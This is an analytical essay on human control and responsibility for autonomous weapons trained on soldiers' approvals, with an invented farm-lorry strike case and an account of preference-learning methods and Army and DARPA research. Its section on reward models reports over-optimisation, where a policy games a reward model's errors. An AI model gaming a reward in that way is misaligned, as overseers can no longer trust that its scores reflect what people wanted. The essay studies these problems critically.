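# Meaningful human control and the responsibility gap in weapons trained on human preferences

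## What is at issue when a weapon learns from its operators?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets by itself once someone has activated it. People must decide beforehand what it will attack. Programmers can write these decisions as rules, or they can train a model on the responses of military operators, who show what they would do in a series of situations or answer yes or no to actions that the system proposes. A preference-trained weapon is an autonomous weapon that got its targeting behaviour wholly or partly from this kind of training.

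Training a weapon on its operators' preferences bears on two older worries about autonomous weapons: whether people remain in control of the force a machine applies, and who is responsible when it kills the wrong person. Governments have discussed both since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They have not agreed on binding rules. The Turkish outlet Anews reported that the treaty's Review Conference of November 2026 ended with a mandate for two more years of expert talks.

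### A definition by function

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on what it does, not on the technology inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how such weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed or sound, and the weapon applies force when the readings fit a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activated it therefore does not know in advance who or what it will strike, or exactly when and where.

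The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Landmines meet it, as do some of the automatic guns that defend warships against incoming missiles. The ICRC excludes weapons that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a person has already chosen, as well as software that advises people but leaves the decision to them.

The United States uses much the same test. The Defense Department's directive defines an autonomous weapon as a system that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*). A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the Pentagon dropped the word "human" before "operator" when it revised the directive in 2023.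 The change probably matters little because, as Sari (2026) points out, the directive defines an operator as a person. The CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, uses similar definitions in its *Rolling text* (2025) and later versions, though its members have argued at length over the details.

The same hardware can be a semi-autonomous or an autonomous weapon, depending on how it is used. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone by the American company Anduril, which can find and track targets and by some measures could run a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target, so in practice the drone works as a semi-autonomous weapon. Similarly, a model trained on soldiers' approvals is advisory if an operator looks at every target it proposes and decides, but the questions about control and blame become hard when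 the operator stops looking.

### Rules, recognisers and learned policies

Designers can fix an autonomous weapon's behaviour in at least three ways, and they differ in what the people involved contribute.

When a weapon follows written rules, an engineer specifies what triggers an attack. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security. Its task can be stated as a rule: if a signal matches a known type of military radar, attack its source. Such a rule may be crude, but anyone with access can read it, and it is usually possible to find out who wrote it.

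A recogniser is a model that learns to name what a sensor picks up. People label thousands of images "tank", "bus" or "lorry", and the model learns which patterns go with which label. The labels are factual claims that a second person can check against the images. How the weapon responds to a tank is a separate question, which a written rule can settle.

The third method trains a policy, a learned rule that maps what the system senses to what it does, directly on demonstrations or approvals. The soldier's mark now means "I would strike this" rather than "this is a lorry". That single bit combines several judgements, such as whether the lorry is carrying ammunition, whether a house is too close behind it, and whether it would be better to wait. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, to refrain from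 attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take precautions. A soldier who marks a scene "approve" has presumably weighed all of this, but the record contains only the mark. Two competent officers may also disagree about a scene without either having made a mistake of fact, so the check that works for a recogniser's labels doesn't work here. A weapon could combine the methods, with a learned policy operating inside limits that somebody wrote down.

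Hiring offers a civilian parallel. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) describe a scenario in which an employer screens job applicants by recorded video interview. To fit the screening to the employer's preferences, developers train the model on interviews with current staff, paired with those employees' annual performance evaluations. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of any score. Evaluations that people wrote to judge their colleagues' work therefore help to determine which applicants are rejected.

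### What "meaningful human control" asks for

The demand for "meaningful human control" took shape in *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls over weapons. The paper challenged a government minister's promise to the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A 2011 Ministry of Defence note had said that moving from a drone that reports targets to one that fires based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided that the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles.

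Article 36 replied that the minister's promise excluded almost nothing. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, so every weapon meets a bare requirement of "human control". The organisation also wanted the operator and the planners to have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects of the attack, and why any specific object has come up as a target. It asked that a person take a positive step to start the attack, and that the people who weighed the information and carried out the attack be accountable for what follows. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must involve more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction.

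Meaningful human control requires people to know enough about what a weapon will do, and to have enough influence over it, for its use of force to count as their own. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly state that humans should remain in control of such systems and thus morally responsible for what the systems do.

The 2013 paper attached this control to *individual attacks*. One attack may include several target objects, but on Article 36's account, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out a series of attacks that each need fresh thought about target and context. Others then adopted the phrase without that qualifier. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) pointed out that this left it unclear whether the object of control was the weapon system, its critical functions, or each attack. The choice matters a great deal for preference-trained weapons, because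 soldiers who spent weeks marking scenes have plausibly had some control over the system, but it is much harder to say that they controlled an attack that took place months later without their knowledge.

### The farm lorry: an invented case

In this invented case, an army wants a drone that can attack enemy supply vehicles at night without an operator. Forty operators from one brigade divide 20,000 recorded scenes equally among themselves and mark each one "approve" or "refuse". A contractor trains a model on the marks, and a ministry reviews and accepts the result. The commander of a different brigade, fighting in another region, then activates the weapon over a stretch of road. The weapon destroys a farm lorry parked by the roadside and kills the driver.

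The 40 operators marked 500 different scenes each, so only one person marked each of the 20,000 scenes, and each operator supplied 2.5 per cent of the training data. No scene showed this lorry. In the simplest version of the case, the operators marked honestly, the contractor and the ministry did the work their contracts and procedures required, and the commander followed the instructions.

It is hard to judge whether a lorry is a lawful target because its legal status can change within the hour. Objects such as tanks and warships are military objectives by nature, but a civilian vehicle becomes one only through its use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but has returned to purely civilian use by the time a weapon strikes it. For this reason, the ICRC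 wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, which would have ruled out farm lorries as targets.

Distinguishing a supply lorry from a farmer's lorry requires what the ICRC's earlier paper calls "nuanced, context-dependent cues", which generalised target profiles handle badly. That difficulty is also the best reason for trying to train a weapon on its operators' approvals. If nobody can write the rule down, an army may hope that a model can learn it from people who know how to apply it.

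### Four meanings of "responsible"

The question "Who is responsible for the driver's death?" is ambiguous. Suppose one of the forty operators approved strikes on a dozen parked lorries in her 500 scenes.

She may have helped to cause the death, in the minimal sense that a cause is anything that made a difference. Her marks pushed the model some way towards firing on parked lorries. The contractor, the ministry, the commander and the weapon are also causes in this sense, and a landslide can be responsible for a death in the same way.

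Whether she is to blame is a further, moral question. A person is normally to blame only if she did something wrong, knew or should have known what might result, and could have acted otherwise. If all twelve lorries really were carrying ammunition, it is hard to see what she did wrong.

The duty to explain oneself is different again, because it comes with a role and doesn't depend on a finding of fault. An investigator could reasonably ask the operator why she approved a particular scene. The commander has to explain why the weapon was active over that road on that night, even if the decision was a good one.

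Finally, legal liability is any consequence the law imposes on a person or body, such as a criminal sentence or a duty to pay. It does not always coincide with blame. A state may have to compensate a family even though no official behaved badly, and a person may deserve blame for something no court can punish.

The philosophers Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow argued in the 2000s that machines of this general kind can open a *responsibility gap*, in which a machine causes harm that someone should answer for, but no one meets the conditions for being responsible. This gap mainly concerns blame, so it can exist even when the harm has many causes, many people owe explanations, and a government pays compensation. A related problem, the *problem of many hands*, arises when so many people each contributed a little to an outcome that holding any one of them responsible for it seems unfair. The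 lorry case could produce both. In the 2025 draft of the CCW's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, states provisionally agreed that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines", which rules out blaming the drone but doesn't establish which person is responsible.

### Two opposed answers

On one view, people never lost control of the weapon in the lorry case. Soldiers with experience of the work said 20,000 times whether they would strike or hold fire, and the weapon carries out those judgements, having been trained on both their refusals and their approvals. By comparison, a programmer who writes a targeting rule may never have seen a supply route, and an older munition lands where someone aimed it, whoever has walked into the building since. Commanders also routinely rely on troops trained by other officers, and this is not taken to mean that they have given up control.

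Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, gives an example that helps defenders of the trained weapon. If an archer's arrow has stabilisers that steer it back to its programmed path, no human controls it in flight, yet it still acts in accordance with human intent. But Devitt's archer has chosen the target, so a defender of the trained weapon must extend the idea from an intention about a target to an intention about a way of choosing targets.

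Some governments also dispute the assumption that control requires constant supervision of the weapon. In September 2026, according to an unofficial automatic transcript from the United Nations, Turkey said for the record that references to control in the expert group's text should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey was speaking of autonomous weapons in general, and its statement leaves open whether training by example provides the control that is still required.

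The opposing view starts from the strike itself and holds that no one decided to attack this lorry and kill its driver. The operators judged recordings, the contractor fitted a model, the ministry assessed it, and the commander chose a road and a time. The case fails Article 36's standard on information alone, because no one knew why the weapon had selected that object.

The ICRC's reading of existing law supports the same conclusion. Under this reading, because users of an autonomous weapon cannot know the particular target, they must judge beforehand whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The commander in the case would therefore need to know how the model treats parked lorries, at night, in a region its trainers never marked. The answer depends partly on the habits of judgement of the forty people who trained it, none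 of whom is there to ask. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that where many users interact with an AI system, responsibility can become "a diffuse concept for which no one feels morally engaged". Their warning concerns people who use a system together, but it seems to apply at least as much to people who train one together, since they may never learn that the weapon fired.

Armies have always divided the work of killing. A gunner who fires a shell often cannot see where it lands and relies on an observer's coordinates. Defenders can fairly cite this against anyone who objects to division as such. But the observer looked at the target, whereas in the lorry case the operators looked only at 500 scenes that may or may not have resembled it. The first answer holds only if their marks on those scenes count as a judgement on the lorry, and they can count only if the model learned from them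 roughly what the operators meant.

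## How do demonstrations and approvals become a weapon's behaviour?

Engineers developed the methods for learning from human examples on robots, video games and chatbots, but the mathematics is the same whatever the system is used for. Each method has a *loss*, a number that measures how badly a model fits the human examples, and a procedure that adjusts the model to reduce it. Depending on the method, the model predicts the action a person took, the goal behind a series of actions, or a person's verdict on a proposed action.

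### Copying recorded actions

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method. Its data are pairs of a situation and the action a person took in it. The policy gives every available action a probability, and training raises the probabilities of the actions people took. *Ratatouille* (2025), a paper on robots that drive among pedestrians, defines the loss as the average of −log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*. Reducing this loss raises the average log-probability of the recorded actions.

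Suppose ten scenes look alike to the model, and operators approved a strike in seven of them and refused in three. If the policy gives approval a probability of 0.9, its average loss over the ten scenes is 0.76. The loss reaches its minimum, 0.61, at a probability of 0.7, so the best fit reproduces the operators' split. It does not record the reason for the split, because the fitted probability would be 0.7 whether the three refused scenes contained something that the model's inputs leave out or three of the operators were more cautious than the rest.

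When the action is a quantity, such as a steering angle, engineers usually minimise the squared distance between the predicted and recorded actions, which makes the best fit an average. If half the drivers pass an obstacle one metre to its left and half pass one metre to its right, the policy with the lowest loss drives straight into it. Engineers who notice this problem can avoid it by letting the model represent several possible actions. The method also assumes that the expert acted optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, so it gives recorded mistakes as much weight as good decisions.

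### Working back from actions to a reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a number that scores what the system does, and searches by trial and error for a policy that maximises it. Ng and Russell reversed the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which seeks the reward behind behaviour presumed to be optimal. In practice, engineers first infer a reward that explains the demonstrations and then train a policy against it, as described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field.

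People don't always take the best option, so the method needs some way to allow for imperfect demonstrations. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a formula that researchers still use; *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives it in the same form:

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to one. If three routes across a town have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the formula gives them probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A driver may therefore take the second-best route, which would be impossible under a stricter model. "Maximum entropy" means that the formula favours some paths over others only as far as the demonstrations require.

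The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. To fit the weights, a program compares how much of each feature appears in the demonstrated paths and in the paths that the current weights predict. It raises the weight of any feature the predicted paths have too little of, lowers the weight of any they have too much of, and repeats this until the amounts match.

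Ziebart and colleagues tried this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, using GPS records that covered more than 100,000 miles. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 72 per cent for a predictor that chose the fastest way. The researchers described each path with 22 counts of road types, speeds, lanes and turns. If a driver avoided a street because children play there, the GPS records would show the detour, but none of the 22 counts could represent the reason. The fitting procedure would have attributed the detour to something else, perhaps a dislike of narrow roads. Even with better features, many different rewards fit the same demonstrations, including one that gives everything a score of zero.

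### Learning from comparisons and approvals

Some behaviour is easy to recognise and hard to demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. With about an hour of such answers they trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody had demonstrated or written a reward for. Their method fits a *reward model*, which gives each clip a score *r*, using a formula for paired comparisons that statisticians had published in 1952:

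P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Suppose an operator sees two proposed actions, and the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.2. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts a 73 per cent chance that she will prefer A. If she does, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she prefers B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training pushes the two scores further apart in the first case and closer together in the second. The strength of the push equals the probability the model gave to the action she rejected, so an unexpected choice (0.73) moves the scores almost three times as much as an expected one (0.27). Over thousands of choices, the scores settle at the values that best predict the full set.

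*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that only the difference between scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also have given 0.73. The preferred item therefore need not be good. Lambert notes that a chatbot's preferred answer may be wrong, only less wrong than the alternative. Similarly, an operator could prefer strike A to strike B while thinking that both are unlawful. A model trained on such answers can rank strikes even if none of them is acceptable. Making "hold fire" one of the options in each pair would help, because the score of a strike could then be compared with the score of doing nothing.

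In the farm-lorry case, the operators gave a yes or a no instead of a comparison. A model can learn from these answers by predicting P(approve) = sigmoid(r), where r is its score. This fixes the scale, so a score of 0 means a 50 per cent chance of approval and a score of 1 means 73 per cent. That percentage is the predicted chance that one of these forty operators would have approved. It indicates whether the lorry is carrying ammunition only in so far as the operators could tell that from a recording.

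### From scores to actions

A reward model only gives scores, so a system also needs a policy that acts on them. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at the same time. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator while a standard algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward. The second picked pairs of clips from this behaviour and sent them to a person, and the third refitted the reward model to all the answers so far. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the system did, and the reward model's predictions were used in place of their feedback for the rest.

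A policy can earn a high score either by doing what people like or by finding actions that the reward model overrates. The reward model is most reliable near the examples that people judged, and training for higher scores tends to move the policy away from them. Lambert calls the result *over-optimisation* and gives examples from language models, such as repeated text or a sudden change of language. He also describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimised a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's score no longer came with gains in the second's.

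The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty when the policy strays from where it started:

total = reward − λ × (distance from the starting policy)

The distance is normally the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and λ sets how much the distance counts. Suppose the starting policy strikes 10 per cent of the time in a certain kind of scene, and the reward model scores striking 2 points above holding fire. The policy with the best total multiplies each action's starting probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The same operators' marks can therefore produce a policy that strikes 23 per cent of the time with λ at 2, 45 per cent with λ at 1, 86 per cent with λ at 0.5, and always if there is no penalty.

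The penalty also gives weight to the starting policy, wherever it came from. For chatbots, this is usually the model from an earlier stage of training. For a weapon, it might be a policy trained to copy soldiers' demonstrations, or a general model that the contractor built for another customer. A strong penalty would then keep the weapon close to behaviour that the operators had never judged.

A contractor could skip this stage for a weapon that only approves or refuses targets, and let it act whenever the predicted chance of approval is high enough. Somebody then has to choose the threshold, for example by asking how much worse a wrongful strike is than a missed lawful one. If the two are equally bad, the weapon should fire when the strike is more likely right than wrong. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90 per cent, and at ninety-nine times it is 99 per cent.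 If the model had put the chance of approval for the farm lorry at 73 per cent, the weapon would kill the driver at a threshold of 70 per cent but not at 80 per cent.

This calculation treats predicted approval as the probability that a strike is right, which is only as sound as the operators' judgement. Each operator had also applied her own standard of caution before pressing "approve", so the threshold applies a second standard. The problem is worse with a reward model trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the scale. Christiano and colleagues shifted the scores so that their average was zero, which was harmless for a robot learning a backflip. But if a weapon fired at every score above zero, its cut-off would depend on which clips went into the average.

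### What the operators don't decide

In the farm-lorry case, the forty operators supplied the marks, but other people made at least five kinds of decision about how to obtain and use them. An army might plausibly divide the work like this:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Which scenes the operators see | The contractor, from recordings that the army supplies |
| How to word the question, and which answers to allow | The ministry and the contractor, in the labelling instructions |
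| Whose answers to pool, and how to treat disagreement | The army picks the brigade; the contractor cleans and combines the answers |
| Which policy to start from, and how strong to make the penalty | The contractor's engineers |
| The score at which the weapon fires | The contractor proposes it and the ministry accepts it, unless the commander can adjust it |

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and showed people the pairs of clips on which the models' predictions disagreed most. This is a sensible way to save people's time, although the researchers found it made results worse on some tasks. A contractor might do the same, since a model learns very little from a thousand recordings of an empty road. But an operator who sees one borderline lorry after another may start to mark them differently from an operator who sees an ordinary night's traffic. Lambert mentions this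 kind of drift, which training does not account for when it treats each answer as independent.

The wording of the question put to raters can matter just as much. A careful officer could answer no to "Would you strike this?" and yes to "Would a strike be lawful?" Christiano and colleagues gave their raters a description of one or two sentences for each task. According to Lambert, companies that buy preference data for chatbots agree much longer instructions with the supplier, including detailed rulings on awkward cases.

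The answers people are allowed to give also shape the record. Raters in the 2017 experiments could say that they were unable to compare two clips, and the researchers then left the pair out. The operators in the lorry case had to approve or refuse even if they couldn't tell what they were looking at. Some chatbot developers collect answers on scales of up to eight points, but Lambert reports that they commonly reduce these to a plain preference before training. An operator's hesitant approval is then recorded in the same way as a certain one.

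Pooling data from different people raises the question of whether their disagreements are errors. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to all their taxi drivers, after discarding about 30 per cent of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that any answer was random, so their model never predicted an answer with more than 95 per cent confidence. That assumption seems reasonable for people who spent three to five seconds on each pair of clips. In a weapon, it would lead the model to discount some refusals as accidental.

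Nobody could check that assumption from the record in the lorry case, because only one operator marked each scene. An unusually cautious operator therefore looks much like one who happened to get 500 difficult scenes. The army could have checked, with little extra work, by having several people mark the same few hundred scenes.

### When models stand in for the raters

Developers of language models increasingly use AI models instead of people to judge answers during training, mostly because people are expensive. In the September 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert puts the price of one human preference at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, compared with less than a cent for a judgement by a leading AI model. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" of 2022 was an early large-scale example. People wrote a list of principles, and a language model decided which of two answers fitted them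 better. The rest of the training used the model's choices as if a person had made them.

Many recent systems use a *rubric*, a written list of criteria that a model uses to grade each answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model also writes the rubric. It reads a medical or scientific question and a reference answer, then writes 7 to 20 criteria, each with a label such as "essential" or "pitfall". The score on those criteria becomes the reward, and no person compares answers.

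Other methods use human judgement only at the start. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), a paper on image generation, begins with pairs that already carry a preference label. A model drafts five candidate rubrics for each pair, a check removes those that don't support the labelled preference, and a model merges the rest into a single rubric. Another model then applies this rubric to new outputs and assigns the reward. Two layers of machine interpretation therefore separate the original choice from the training signal. In *Autorubric* (2026), experts curated the criteria, about seven for each of 402 prompts, and a commercial model did all the grading during training for about $12. The grader's average score for the trained model rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over three passes through the data and then declined.

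*Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) lists several faults in rubrics: they miss things that matter, treat separate qualities as one, count the same quality twice, and sometimes reward the opposite of what people prefer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) adds that developers typically generate a rubric with one or a few requests to a model, using a single prompt that describes a universal evaluator. If a contractor worked this way, one prompt would replace forty operators, and any disagreement among them would be lost before anyone could study it.

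Lambert doesn't think AI feedback will replace people entirely. As a rule of thumb, he describes human preferences as noisy but not very biased, and AI preferences as consistent but biased, so that the AI's errors run systematically through the data. He also cites research in which the best results came from sending the difficult cases to people and the rest to a model. For a weapon, it would be hard to tell which cases those are. A farm lorry beside a supply road at night, for example, may look routine to a grader.

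These studies concern text and images, and an army need not copy them. If it did, the contractor in the lorry case might use the 20,000 marks to derive a rubric, which a model would then use to grade two million simulated scenes. People would have judged about 1 per cent of the training scenes, and each operator's share would fall from 2.5 per cent to about 0.025 per cent. The operators would still have some influence, because the rubric came from their marks. The rubric would also make the training easier to review, since a ministry lawyer can read a rubric but cannot usefully read 20,000 marks. If it included a criterion that a lorry parked near a supply route after dark is probably hostile, she could see it and cross it out.

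## Are armed forces training systems in this way?

There is no public record of an armed force fielding a weapon that uses learned human preferences to decide whether to fire. The closest published military work involves video games, simulated robots and medical triage. Much of it comes from the US Army Research Laboratory and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

Secret programmes may have gone further, and it would be hard to tell. A drone following a written rule could behave identically over a supply road to one following a policy learned from soldiers' ratings. An observer could not tell which was which unless someone disclosed how the army had trained them. It is also unclear which systems to count. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that there is still no universally accepted standard for deciding whether a system is a fully autonomous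 weapon.

### The Army's experiments with human feedback

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) had nine people teach a program to play an Atari bowling game. Three of the four researchers worked at the Army Research Laboratory. Each trainer watched the program for 15 minutes and signalled whether its play was good or bad, typically about a thousand times. A neural network learned to predict these signals from the screen image, and the program always took the action with the highest predicted signal. Because people take time to react, the researchers applied each signal to what the program had done between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier.

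Six of the nine trainers produced a program that bowled better than they did. They only had to recognise good play, and seeing how many pins fell made that easier. The researchers noticed that trainers tended to wait for this result before judging. The forty operators in the farm-lorry case had no results to see, because they judged proposed strikes that never took place.

According to the Army's own account, *Researchers develop new tools to train robots* (Conant, 2018), the laboratory was interested because it expected soldiers to work beside autonomous "teammates" in places for which neither had trained, and wanted soldiers to be able to correct the machines on the spot. Conant's examples are search and rescue and surveillance, and she does not mention weapons. One of the researchers told her that having a person teach a machine constantly is infeasible in most situations, so the team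 also wanted to reduce human involvement.

Later work took up that aim. In *GUIDE* (2024), a person scores a program's behaviour in real time while a second network learns to predict the scores and eventually takes over the scoring. Nicholas Waytowich, one of the Army researchers behind Deep TAMER, was a co-author. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused the GUIDE recordings of 50 people, who had each given 5 or 10 minutes of feedback on three games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Training then continued for 15 or 50 minutes without them.

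Ji and Chen found that the same person often scored nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suspect that people's expectations rise as a program improves, so that people praise wandering about early on and criticise it later. To address this, they compared scores only within five-second windows and treated small differences as ties. This worked well with the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests. With all 50 people, the results in the treasure hunt were slightly worse than with the original method.

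The researchers got better results by combining feedback from 50 people. They trained a separate reward model on each person's feedback, had all 50 models score the same pairs of clips, and used the average vote as the training label. The programs trained on these labels did best in all three games, and in two they outperformed a program trained on a reward that experts had written.

However, the votes came from the models, and each model voted mostly on clips that the person behind it had never scored. If the contractor in the lorry case did the same, it could report that all forty operators had "voted" on all 20,000 scenes, although each had looked at only 500. An investigator who asked an operator about her vote on a particular lorry might find that she had never seen it.

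### Combining people who disagree

*Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024), from the Army Research Laboratory, addresses the related problem of how to combine the preferences of people whose reliability is unknown. Its method estimates each person's reliability from how their answers vary with everyone else's, whereas a majority vote counts everyone equally. It gives more weight to people who agree more with the rest, because they are probably more accurate if people make mistakes independently.

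The experiments used simulated people to teach simulated robots to walk and run. The researchers gave most of the simulated people error rates between 15 and 40 per cent, roughly the range an earlier study had found in real people. In about 90 per cent of the simulated crowds, the weighted answers were more accurate than a majority vote, usually by less than four percentage points. The paper leaves a study with human participants to future work.

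The method can also show that a crowd contains two camps. In one test, 11 simulated users wanted a robot to run forward and four wanted it to jump high. Early in training, the weights of the two camps fell on either side of zero, so the researchers could have identified the four dissenters without knowing what anyone wanted. After further training, the robot could do both, and the two camps gave such similar answers that the division disappeared from the data. To find out whether its operators disagreed about parked lorries, an army would therefore have to show them scenes on which they might disagree.

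It would also need all forty operators to mark the same scenes, because the method requires every person to answer every question. Another problem is that the method assumes the majority has the right goal in mind. That is harmless when the question is how a robot should walk. But suppose most operators approve strikes on parked vehicles and a cautious minority refuses them, as the law requires. The method would give the minority's answers less weight, and if the weights fell below zero, it would count each refusal as an approval.

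### In the Moment: matching a machine to a person

DARPA's In the Moment programme deals with decisions on which competent people disagree. In announcing it, DARPA (2022) listed combat, medical triage and disaster relief as fields where there is often no single right answer, and noted that two experienced commanders may choose different tactics in the same situation. But the programme has concentrated on triage. DARPA (2023) described a first phase on small military units in austere conditions and a second on mass casualties.

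The researchers measure a few traits in a person's decisions, rather than collecting thousands of approvals, and then set a language model to decide like someone with those traits. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) uses six traits, including fairness, risk aversion and "moral desert", drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. Each test scenario offers choices that correspond to a high or low level of a trait. *ALIGN* (2025) adjusts the model through its prompt, without retraining it. In one of its scenarios, a thief is the more seriously injured of two patients, and the unadjusted model chooses to treat him first. A model set to give more weight to moral desert might choose the other patient.

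*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a study of 64 military medical staff by the programme's evaluation team. The team measured four traits in each participant, such as how strongly they prioritise members of their own unit. Participants then saw decisions by several AI systems, rated their trust in each, and chose which one they would rather delegate to. They preferred a system matched to their traits over an unadjusted one in 85 per cent of these choices.

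However, alignment was only weakly correlated with the trust ratings (about 0.22), accounting for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in trust. The experiment also measured only whether people would hand over a decision, in line with the programme's hypothesis that people will be more willing to delegate to algorithms aligned with them (DARPA, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). A medic who unfairly favours his own unit may well prefer a system that does the same, and his choice would count towards the 85 per cent.

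Like a rubric, this approach leaves a short record that a reviewer can read and object to, which is its more useful feature for the lorry case. But the record is only as good as the list of traits, and in its 2025 document DARPA was still looking for attributes that predict trust and ways to measure them.

DARPA wants algorithms that do more than advise. Its podcast page describes algorithms "trusted to independently make decisions" in difficult domains, particularly battlefield triage. Kitware, a contractor that builds some of the algorithms, writes in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025, aims at "human-off-the-loop delegation" and extends the work to cybersecurity. That is the contractor's own description, and the evaluation team's slides list cyber defence only as a possible direction for future research. None of the published experiments involved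 a weapon, although researchers could presumably score a commander's tolerance of risk to civilians in much the same way as a medic's loyalty to his unit.

### Commercial models and simulated battles

Army researchers have also used a commercial language model to plan attacks, though only in a game. In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of forces and excerpts from military doctrine. Within seconds, the model wrote a plan with an order for every friendly unit, such as to attack towards a location or engage a particular enemy unit. The researchers ran the plans in a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. A commander is meant to review the plan, ask for changes in ordinary language and approve the final version.

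The human feedback in the experiment consisted of two standard instructions, one of which was to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's. The best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert and lost more of its own units than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich think this may be because the model gave each unit a single order at the start, while the human expert and the other programs could adjust throughout the battle. The score rewarded destroying enemy units and crossing bridges, deducted points for retreats and friendly losses, and did not include civilians.

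This was decision support, and the instructions changed one plan without training the model. The model's general habits came from OpenAI's training, and companies typically shape their chat models using the preferences of paid raters. Those raters judged answers to ordinary users, probably with no idea that an army might ask the same model which unit should attack which target. The experiment did not test whether their preferences affected the plans.

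People outside any chain of command could therefore influence a military plan. In the lorry case, the army knows who its forty operators are and can question them about their marks. It could not identify or question a software company's raters, and it would also depend on the company's terms of use. In the Moment similarly depends on outside developers. McVay and colleagues report that their alignment results held across different language models, including models from Mistral and DeepSeek.

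One of the methods that Goecks and Waytowich used for comparison was closer to training a weapon by example. In an earlier Army study, researchers had used a single human demonstration of the same simulated battle to build a series of exercises for a program that controlled each friendly unit. The program then learned by trial and error over 112,000 simulated battles. A human example had therefore helped to train a policy that directed armed units, but the person was playing a game, and most of the learning took place without them.

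### Combat recordings and the line between advice and attack

DARPA has worked on agents that learn air combat, and Ukraine has used footage from its combat drones to train models. Learning from combat is not enough to make a weapon preference-trained, so whether either is an example of the training discussed here depends on what humans contributed. If an air-combat agent learns from a score that engineers wrote, such as one that rewards staying behind an opponent, the human preferences are in the score. If it copies recorded pilots, or learns from their verdicts on its manoeuvres, the pilots are training operators in much the same sense as the forty soldiers.

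Drone footage can train a recogniser if people label the vehicles in it. If developers pair the same video with the pilot's controls, including the moment the pilot chose to attack, each flight becomes a demonstration. A model could then learn which vehicles pilots attacked as well as what they looked like. The pilots would have been fighting at the time and may never have agreed to train a model. Their recorded choices would also include any mistakes and unlawful attacks that nobody had removed.

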